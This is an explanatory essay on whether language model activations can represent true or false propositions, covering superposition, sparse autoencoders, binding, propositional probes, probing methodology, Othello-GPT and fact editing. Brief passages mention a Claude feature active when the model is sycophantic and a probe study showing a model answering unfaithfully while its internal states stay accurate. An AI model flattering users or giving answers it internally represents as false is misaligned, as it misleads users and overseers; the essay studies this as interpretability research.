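Directions are easiest to tell apart when they are at right angles, because activity along one then has no effect on the reading for another. But a space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 such directions, and a language model deals with far more people, places and topics than that. It can fit in more directions if they are only roughly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and they call whatever has its own direction a feature.

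For example, two units can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If A and B are both active, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. In both cases the positive readings identify the right features. But if all three are active, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same as if none were active.

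Two units can carry three features provided that all three rarely occur together. Most features of language are rare enough for this, since few passages mention both Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows very fast as dimensions are added. But these directions interfere with one another, because activity along one produces faint readings along many others. A slight reading for Paris may therefore be a side effect of something unrelated. If any activity along the Paris direction counted as representing Paris, networks would be full of accidental representations.

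To recover the features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activation vectors by way of a very wide middle layer. In a common form, the rule is

f = ReLU(Wh + b), and then ĥ = Df + c,

where h is the original vector, f lists the activities in the middle layer, ĥ is the reconstruction and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Training pushes ĥ towards h but penalises activity in f, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few ingredients out of a large stock. Each ingredient is a direction in the original activation space. Researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

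Chalmers discusses Anthropic's 2024 use of autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's output constantly referred to the bridge. But other bridges could also activate that unit, and only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs had a unit of their own. Chalmers thinks a larger autoencoder might develop units for missing concepts. The list of features would then grow without any change in Claude. Since a state's truth should not depend on the size of someone's autoencoder, finding a unit in one is only preliminary evidence of a vehicle. The amplification result is stronger evidence because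 it shows that the unit's direction affects the model's own processing.

### An active concept is not yet a truth

Only a claim about something can be true or false, so an active Paris feature is neither, just like the name "Paris". An active France feature would only add a second name, which still wouldn't make a claim about either place.

A possible exception is a state that has a truth condition but no parts. A thermostat, in Chalmers's example, plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, though it has no symbol for "now" or for the room. The time and place of the reading determine what it is about. Features could work similarly. Chalmers mentions one in Claude that supposedly encodes that some code is unsafe. When it is active, its content might be that this code is unsafe, which would be false if the code were harmless. The Paris feature might likewise mean that this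 passage is about Paris, which would be true even if the passage claimed that Paris is in Peru.

Not every feature represents something even in this limited way. The same study found a feature that is active when Claude is sycophantic, or flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may just be part of what produces the behaviour.

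The proposition that Paris is in France is not about the current input or situation, so the thermostat model can't account for it. A network could in principle have a separate feature for that proposition. But Chalmers considers it out of the question that every proposition has its own feature, so a network would have to represent most propositions by combining the features for their parts.

### The binding problem

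A network could combine features by adding their vectors, but the sum may not preserve which feature goes with which. This is called the binding problem. Suppose the vectors are Greg = (0.6, 0.8), Ana = (0.8, −0.6), Italy = (2, 1) and Peru = (1, 3). "Greg lives in Italy, Ana in Peru" and "Greg lives in Peru, Ana in Italy" use the same four vectors, so both sum to (4.4, 4.2). If Greg does live in Italy and Ana in Peru, the first description is true and the second is false, but the network's state is the same for both. Adding a vector for "lives in" doesn't help, because it shifts both sums equally.

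The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a solution in the late 1980s. He distinguished roles from the fillers that occupy them and combined each role with its filler by multiplication. In this example, the roles are Greg's country and Ana's country, the fillers are Italy and Peru, and the vectors for Greg and Ana can serve as the role vectors. The tensor product multiplies each number in the role vector by each number in the filler vector. Four units can hold the result, which is easiest to read as two rows.

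| State | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Greg ⊗ Italy | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Ana ⊗ Peru | (0.8, 2.4) | (−0.6, −1.8) |
| **Sum: Greg in Italy, Ana in Peru** | (2, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Greg ⊗ Peru | (0.6, 1.8) | (0.8, 2.4) |
| Ana ⊗ Italy | (1.6, 0.8) | (−1.2, −0.6) |
| **Sum: Greg in Peru, Ana in Italy** | (2.2, 2.6) | (−0.4, 1.8) |

The two sums now differ. Multiplying the rows by the numbers in Greg's vector and adding the results gives the vector for Greg's country. The first sum gives 0.6 × (2, 3) + 0.8 × (1, −1) = (2, 1), which is Italy, and the second gives (1, 3), which is Peru. The answers are exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. But a full tensor product of two 768-number vectors would need 589,824 units, so practical versions compress the result, which introduces some error.

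### Constituents that are not there

Tensor products became central to a dispute about whether networks can have structured thoughts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that Ana loves Greg can also think that Greg loves Ana. They explained this by saying that both thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements. In their view, the constituents are literally parts of the thought, so whenever a representation of Ana's loving Greg occurs, a representation of Ana occurs within it, much as the word "Ana" occurs in the sentence. Mental processes can then respond to structure alone. A process that moves from "p and q" to "p" only has to detach a part, whatever p and q are about.

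They presented defenders of neural networks with a dilemma. If a network has a separate, unstructured state for each proposition, it could have the state for "Ana loves Greg" without the one for "Greg loves Ana", which would make the systematicity of thought an accident. If its states do have constituents that its processes respond to, the network is just another way to build a traditional symbol system, and the theory of thought can ignore it as a programmer ignores the wiring of a chip.

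Smolensky replied that tensor products avoid both alternatives. They have structure, because the fillers can be recovered and the same operations can combine any role with any filler. But they are not strings of symbols. The combined state representing that Greg lives in Peru and Ana in Italy is (2.2, 2.6), (−0.4, 1.8). Peru's vector, (1, 3), appears nowhere in it, and no unit is reserved for Greg or Peru.

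Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a constituent that is not present cannot cause anything. One can calculate (1, 3) from the combined state, but also countless other vectors. Smolensky answered that networks process the whole state at once and that the constituents help explain what the processing achieves. In the example, connections with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would pass Peru's vector to the next layer in a single step. Work by Chalmers from 1990 supports the general idea. He trained a network to convert compressed codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without extracting the words first.

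Smolensky's answer seems adequate about causation, because the choice of country bound to Greg physically affects later units. Fodor and Pylyshyn still have a point about systematicity, since tensor products don't guarantee that a network will learn to form every combination. But a state can be true or false without belonging to a perfectly systematic mind. A Tarski-style derivation of truth needs parts that can be assigned reference, and parts that the network can recover and use may well be enough.

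### A network with sixteen propositions

Other philosophers asked how a network stores what it has learned. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a small network that classified sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have scales", as true or false. Sixteen input units encoded the proposition, and four further units processed it. Training pushed a single output unit towards 1 for true propositions and towards 0 for false ones, and the network learned to classify all sixteen correctly.

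Ramsey and his co-authors argued that no part of this network stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Every verdict depends on weights throughout the network, and the same weights also produce the other verdicts. They trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the original network's throughout, and no identifiable component corresponded to the extra proposition.

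They claimed that ordinary beliefs are functionally discrete. A person can acquire or lose one belief while the rest stay much the same, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that she can talk to her research assistant there. Either belief could lead her to go, but on a given day only the one about e-mail may do so. In the network, it makes no sense to ask which of the stored propositions caused a verdict. They concluded that if human memory works like the network, there are no beliefs of the kind that common sense assumes. For the correspondence theorist, this would mean that the weights contain nothing that is made true by the fact that dogs have fur.

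Some critics pointed to the activations. Each input produces its own pattern over the four middle units, and Andy Clark, among others, argued that analysing how these patterns cluster can reveal meaningful states that are hard to see in the list of weights. Ramsey and his co-authors had already objected that people keep their beliefs while asleep, whereas an activation pattern disappears with its input. This is a reasonable objection to identifying stored beliefs with activations, but it doesn't show that the patterns can't be true or false while they last.

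Smolensky defended stored beliefs more directly. A complete setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. For each proposition, some region of that space contains all the settings that make the network classify it as true. The network stores the proposition by having weights in that region. Its weights can be in many such regions at once, just as a house can be both north of a river and within a mile of a station, although no part of the house makes it north of the river. Propositions would then have distinct vehicles without having separate components. It remains unclear whether such overlapping properties can cause things separately, as Alice's beliefs can.

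The network was also so small that it almost had to use the same weights for everything. Later experiments on language models suggest that facts are stored more separately in larger networks, though far from completely. Chalmers reviews one such experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J. They disrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the original activity at different layers to see where this brought the answer back. Apart from activations at the very end of the processing, restoring certain middle-layer activations had the most effect. By changing the weights there, the researchers made the model place the tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

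After this edit, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the edit did not simply replace a single belief. Edits can also have unintended effects. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha 2026) cites an experiment in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Facts stored in language models are therefore less independent than entries in a list, though they are not inseparable like those in the sixteen-proposition network.

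### Looking for propositions in language models

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) describes an early search for active propositions. The researchers used two models, BART and T5, and two kinds of text, one about pouring and draining beakers of coloured liquid and the other from text-based games with rooms, keys and chests. After each passage, they tested whether a probe could classify propositions such as "The chest contains the key" as true, false or undetermined. The text implied some of these propositions without stating them. For instance, if someone takes the only key out of a chest, the chest is now empty.

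In the games, the probe got every proposition right for 95% of objects and pairs of objects with BART and 97% with T5. Much of this task was easy, since a baseline that used no language model reached 82%. On a stricter measure, which required every proposition about the whole situation to be right, the probe scored 49% with BART and 54% with T5, while the baseline scored 2%. For the beakers, the probe's scores on the stricter measure were only 8% and 14%. The models therefore carried real but incomplete information about the situations.

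Such information may not be gathered in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts about moving objects among seven boxes and found, using probes, no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes in the vector at the final position. Anyone looking for propositions may therefore have to look across several vectors. Transformers can still learn to track changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that models trained to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps consistently learned one of two mechanisms for doing so.

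Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this and addressed the binding problem as well. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it does not have to add Greg, Ana, Italy and Peru together. It still has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had suggested that it does so with a kind of tag. In their notation, the vectors for the kth person and that person's country are

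Z(person) = f(person) + b(k), and Z(country) = f′(country) + b′(k),

where f and f′ encode the person and the country, and b and b′ are the tags. Greg and Italy have matching tags, and so do Ana and Peru.

To locate the tags, Feng and colleagues took texts about two people and moved the tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. They then made small changes to the vectors for the people and the countries and measured which pairs of changes made the right answer more likely. They found 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, that carried most of the binding. When they exchanged just this part of two people's vectors, the model answered questions about each person with the other's country. The exchange also worked in texts about three people, although they had found the dimensions using texts about only two.

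The complete method, which they call a propositional probe, first uses simple probes to find names, countries, occupations and foods in the vectors, and then pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose tag matches best. They built the probe from templated sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy", then tested it on stories that conveyed the same information and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each text contained six propositions about two people. The overlap score in the table is the number of correct propositions found, divided by the number of distinct propositions in the probe's list and the correct list combined. The last two columns show how well the model did when the researchers asked it questions instead.

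| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |

When they replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. This is the score for getting three of six pairs right, since the two lists would then share three of nine different propositions. So the probe's success depends on the tags as well as on recognising names and countries.

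Fodor and Pylyshyn might still object that, although the constituents are present, no single vector represents Greg's living in Italy. Tensor products have the opposite problem, since the combined state exists but does not contain its constituents. However, the words of a written sentence are also spread out in space, and readers treat them as belonging together. The exchange experiment shows that later stages of the model treat vectors with matching tags in a similar way, so it is reasonable to regard the pair of tagged vectors as one vehicle.

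The probe shows less about predication, because it does not test for a representation of living in a place. It labels every pair of a name and a country "lives in", since countries occur in these texts only as places where people live. Given only the sentence "Greg does not live in Italy", it would output that Greg lives in Italy if it recognised both words. The tags show that the model associates Greg with Italy, but not how it distinguishes living there from having left. The method is also unreliable for longer lists of people. With three people, the match between tags did not clearly separate the second from the third.

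### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

A state that represents a complete proposition may still not be true or false in the way that a belief is, because, as Chalmers stresses, a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. It might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, has it as a goal, or is supposing it to work out what would follow. Similarly, a thermostat's reading and its setting can both concern the room's being at 70 degrees. If the room is at 60, the reading is false, but the setting is merely unfulfilled.

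The evidence about tags does not settle what attitude the model has toward the content it represents. The people in those texts are invented, so "Carol lives in Italy" does not correspond to anything about a real Carol. The model's state might have the content that according to the text Carol lives in Italy, or it might be more like a supposition the model adopts while reading. In the test with "Always answer the opposite", the pairs inside the model remained accurate while its answers became mostly wrong. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can represent the text faithfully while responding unfaithfully. The result does show that the pairs are not just the answer the model is about to give. But the prompt had told the model to give opposite answers, and a model needs to keep track of the correct answer to reverse it.

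To tell belief from supposition, researchers would need to test a state's effects across a wider range of contexts. A supposition that Paris is in Peru should affect reasoning only within the hypothetical, whereas a belief should also affect answers and plans on other topics. Chalmers notes that causal tracing (the method used on GPT-J) and probing have so far been applied only to belief-like states, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. The two approaches can work together, since a state counts as a belief partly because of its effect on behaviour, which interventions can reveal.

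Stored and active attitudes also need different treatment. An active judgement has a vehicle that exists at a particular time, so one can ask which vector or set of vectors is true. A stored belief is harder to locate. Chalmers observes that anyone who believes p arguably also has the stored belief that p or q, for any q. That would make the number of stored beliefs infinite, and a network can't have a separate component for each. More plausibly, the weights store the proposition that Paris is in France by disposing the network to form active states with that content when the subject comes up. The stored belief would then be true under the same condition as those states, even while the network is processing something else.

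### Mácha's case against propositions

Mácha argues that current language models hallucinate, or assert falsehoods fluently and confidently, mainly because they have no adequate internal representation of propositions as truthbearers. On his view, they represent meaning at the level of tokens, but truth belongs to sentences and propositions. Cleaner training data would therefore not solve the problem, because a network could still combine words it understood perfectly into a false sentence.

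He requires three things of a proposition inside a model. It must have a definite value, such as true, false or a probability. Someone must be able to find and change it independently of other propositions. And training, the model's design or an outside source of knowledge must link it to a verifiable state of affairs, or to a reliable substitute such as a curated database. His main evidence concerns independence, and includes the edit about Namibia that also affected Moscow.

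Mácha accepts that models represent atomic propositions, but says that the representation of each is distributed over a vast number of vectors. His thesis is therefore less drastic than his title, *Language Without Propositions*, suggests. The disagreement is about whether a distributed representation that overlaps with others can be a truthbearer.

An internal state does not seem to need independence from other states to be true or false. If a cartographer moves a city on a map, its distance from every other city on the map changes too, but the map can still be right or wrong about where the city is. Human beliefs are not fully independent either, since someone who learns that a friend has moved to Peru will revise many other beliefs. Mácha acknowledges that Wittgenstein, whose atomism inspired the independence requirement, eventually abandoned the idea of independent atomic propositions.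 Mácha treats independence as an ideal for engineers, which is sensible because a correction about Namibia should not damage a model's answers about Russia.

Hallucinations do not show that propositions are missing either. Mácha argues that a system must represent propositions to avoid falsehood. Even if so, a system that represents propositions may still get many of them wrong, as people do. He replies that human mistakes occur against a background of mostly true and justified beliefs, whereas a model produces true and false statements by the same statistical process. But statements produced by the same process could also draw on the same background of information, and the experiments with tags found structured information that the model uses in answering. Mácha also maintains that the middle layers, where Chalmers and others look for propositions, form during the adjustments after a model's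 main training. The 2021 results of Li and colleagues count against this, because their probes' success came mostly from the initial training on general text. In the games, T5 scored 94% for individual objects and pairs even without further training on game texts.

Mácha proposes giving each atomic proposition its own vector, ideally at right angles to all the others. This would eliminate interference, but a space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 such vectors. Sixty names and sixty countries yield 3,600 propositions about who lives where, and adding sixty occupations would bring the total to 7,200. With tags, a model needs only a vector for each name, country and occupation, plus enough tags for the people in the current text. Letting the proposition vectors overlap would make room for more of them but bring back the interference.

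The tag experiments better indicate where to look for a truthbearer in current models, namely in combinations of vectors that the network treats as belonging together. They don't establish that such a combination has content about the world or that the model believes it. Research on truth directions addresses the separate question of whether the network marks the combination as true.

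## Information and use, tested on a network that plays Othello

The tags that link Greg with Italy show which vectors a language model treats as belonging together, but not what gives those vectors their content. One long-standing proposal is that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature. An activation vector might then represent Paris because it carries information about Paris. Many philosophers add that the system must also use the information. One of the most detailed tests of both conditions is a series of experiments on a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

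### What it is to carry information

According to the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that p when, against suitable background conditions, p is certain given the state: P(p | state) = 1 (set out in Goldstein and Levinstein 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). Other philosophers require only that the state raises the probability of p: P(p | state) > P(p).

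Suppose a square on a board is equally likely to hold a black or a white disc. A unit in a network is active in 90% of cases where the disc is black and in 10% of cases where it is white. When the unit is active, the probability that the disc is black rises from 0.5 to 0.9. On the weaker definition, but not on Dretske's, the unit's activity carries the information that the disc is black.

Researchers who study networks usually measure an average over many cases, called mutual information:

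I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here Z is the property of interest, h is the activation vector, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the vector is known, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty afterwards. In the example, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about the disc.

None of these definitions works well for the proposition that Paris is in France. Paris is in France whatever a network is doing, so the probability is 1 given any state. Under Dretske's definition, every state therefore carries this information, including the state of a pebble. Under the weaker definition, no state carries it, because nothing can raise a probability above 1. The mutual information is also zero. An experiment therefore needs something that varies from one input to the next. The position of the discs in a board game varies with every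 move, and researchers can calculate it exactly.

### Why information is cheap

Even for things that vary, carrying information is a very easy condition to meet. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* with a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, according to which processing can lose information but never add any. A network computes its vectors from the input alone, so

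I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S),

where T is some property, S is the input sentence and R is the network's vectors for it. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is almost certain in practice, the two sides are equal. The vectors then carry precisely as much information about grammar, or about anything else, as the sentence did before the network touched it. The same holds for a network with random weights.

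Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well founded, at least in this sense. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) concluded instead, in *Conditional probing*, that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the readable version, because in principle someone could decrypt it, but the readable version is far more useful. They propose measuring usable information, the information that a limited family of probes, such as all linear ones, can extract. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. Usable information seems the better measure here, because the later layers of a network are also limited in what they can extract from a vector.

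The result then depends on the choice of probe, and a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

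| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One middle layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One middle layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes identify parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 units could have done so largely by memorising words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues objected that, in terms of mutual information, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and finding the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Their objection is sound if mutual information is what matters, but much weaker if the question is what a network has made easy to extract.

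Barez and colleagues still include control tasks among the standard checks in 2026, although researchers have to adapt them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state occurred. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary for probes that count the letters in a word, because the test words never appeared in training, so memorising the training words could not help.

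Two simpler comparisons are also common. One applies the same probe to an untrained network with the same design and random weights. The other predicts the property from simple features of the input, without using the network.

### Harding's tests for information and use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something that the network ignores. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person who navigates with the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink. Yetman therefore counts the map as representing only the streets. On this view, the map would not represent the streets either for someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk.

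Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into experiments. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and individual vectors could misrepresent the property. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

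The test for information is whether someone can train a probe whose average loss on new inputs stays below a chosen threshold. The usual measure of loss, cross-entropy, can't be lower on average than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once the vector h is known. A low loss therefore guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between Z and h. Harding stresses that the information belongs to the whole pattern of vectors across many inputs. A single vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

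To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention called ablation. Researchers change a vector so that probes predict the property with less certainty, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. For example, suppose a model is predicting the verb after "the man with the children", and researchers remove the information that the subject is singular. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change, it should now give each about 50%. If it switches to "was" instead, the tense has changed rather than the number, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

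Ideally the change would affect every plausible probe for the property and leave every other property alone, but nobody can check that it does. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for a list of properties that might otherwise explain the results, and comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size, so the evidence for use is a matter of degree. A second kind of intervention changes the vector so that the probes output a particular different value, for instance "plural" instead of "singular". The Othello experiments use this second kind.

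### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose three adjacent squares in a line are empty, white and black. Black may play on the empty square, which turns the white disc black. If the middle disc were already black, that line would not make the move legal. Because discs keep changing colour, a list of who played where does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

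Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on such lists for *Emergent World Representations*. The network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or any indication of which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 games between expert players. Both learned to predict the next move.

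On new games, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on expert games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached at any layer.

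| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with a middle layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe did far better, but a probe of that kind might solve the task itself. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the vectors might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the list. The result from the untrained network makes this unlikely, because its vectors also preserve a good deal about the moves, yet the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong. But random weights might scramble the moves too badly for a probe to recover them, so the comparison alone does not rule this explanation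 out.

### Editing the encoded board

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the network's activation vector until the probe reported a different board, with one disc changed from white to black or the reverse. They repeated the step

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activation vector, L measures how far the probe's report is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. Changing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also take in information from unaltered vectors. In one case, the next layer simply restored the disc's original colour. The researchers therefore made the change at a middle layer and again at every layer after it.

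If the network uses the encoded board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it received has not changed. For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were judged against the altered boards.

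Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have learned what to do on them from examples. Still, it averaged only 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions. These low error counts are also some evidence that the intervention left other properties alone, as Harding requires, since accidental changes to other squares would often have changed which moves were legal.

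The researchers also changed the squares one at a time and measured how much each change reduced the probability of the network's top-ranked move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were exactly those that made the move legal. In the version trained on expert games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if it had learned to predict good moves and not just legal ones. The two versions seem to use information about the board for somewhat different purposes, each fitting its training.

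### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. A linear probe for black, white and empty classified at best about 75% of squares correctly, while one for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

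The rules are the same for both players, so a network that labels discs as "mine" or "yours" needs to learn them only once. This labelling also explains why colour was hard to read. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. No single direction in activation space can give high values in both of those cases and low values in the other two, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour reliably.

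With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board without gradual adjustment, by adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the chosen square at each layer. After they changed a disc's owner, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 for no intervention. Removing a disc led to only 0.02 errors. This is good evidence that the directions match the way the network itself uses information about the board.

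Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares these probes with a floor, which is the best score that simple features of the input can achieve without the network. For Othello, Garg used a summary of which player placed each disc, ignoring all changes of colour. This was enough to get 80% of squares right for black, white and empty, whereas the linear probe managed only 74%. In other words, the linear probe for colour did worse than a method that looked at no activations. For mine, yours and empty, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. Garg calculates the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves as

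(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is 100% because the moves determine the board completely. The share is −30% for the colour probe and 92% for the mine-and-yours probe, using unrounded scores. The network's vectors therefore make the effects of the changes of colour easy to read, not just the placement of discs.

The new labels also affect what the states would have to match to be true. A state that means the disc on E6 is black would stay true until a player captured the disc. If it instead means that the disc belongs to the player about to move, it would become false after one turn unless the network updated it. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a network. Black and white were the obvious categories for human observers, and a probe for them was accurate if it was complex enough.

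### Local rules or a model of the board

An accurate record of the board doesn't show how the network produces it. A human player would normally update the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this over a whole game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need as many layers as there are moves, and a game can have 60. They also found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it computed the complete board, and probes for the board became less accurate. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler methods may be enough to find them.

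Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 proposed that it relies on many local rules. One unit, for example, seems to implement the rule that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the error. Other units detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. Together, units in three of the middle and later layers identified about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements with very high accuracy. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single general method, but thought it more likely that it uses only local rules.

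This counts against the idea that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of the game in anything like the form people state them. It counts less clearly against the claim that the network represents the board. The rule about A4 changes the activations along the same directions that the probes read and the interventions alter. Many separate rules therefore contribute to a shared record of the squares, which the units that detect legal moves can use. Similarly, a weather map filled in using hundreds of local rules of thumb would still be right or wrong about where it was raining.

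The late-game findings are a more direct challenge, since they suggest that the network does not always need the record. But when Nanda and colleagues altered the encoded board in 1,000 positions from the second half of games, the network averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. So the network used the encoded board even when it was probably also using simpler methods. Its use of the record can be partial, and Harding's test is designed to apply to one input at a time.

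Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with an accuracy of up to 99%, and found that different models had learned very similar features. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. It shows that the information is present in many models and is not a quirk of one network. But similar features could result from either local rules or a general method, and finding them does not show how a model uses them.

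### Editing facts in language models

Every consequence of an edit to Othello-GPT is easy to check because its world is tiny. Kevin Meng and colleagues attempted something similar with a language model and real facts in their experiments on the Eiffel Tower. Causal tracing, which restores parts of a disrupted run, tests use without a probe. It therefore shows where later layers get information they need, but not what that information is. A restored vector might carry the tower's location, or it might only identify the tower so that later layers can look up the location.

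Editing the model to place the tower in Rome was a stronger test because it specified a new content. The edit also changed the weights, so it affected every later prompt, not just one run. But such an edit can easily be superficial. Meng and colleagues tested rewordings of each edited sentence and found that one simpler method, which retrained the weights but limited how much they could change, often changed the model's completion of the original sentence but not of its paraphrases. An edit that only alters how the model continues certain words is poor evidence that the model had a state with the content that the tower is in Paris, since that content does not depend on the wording.

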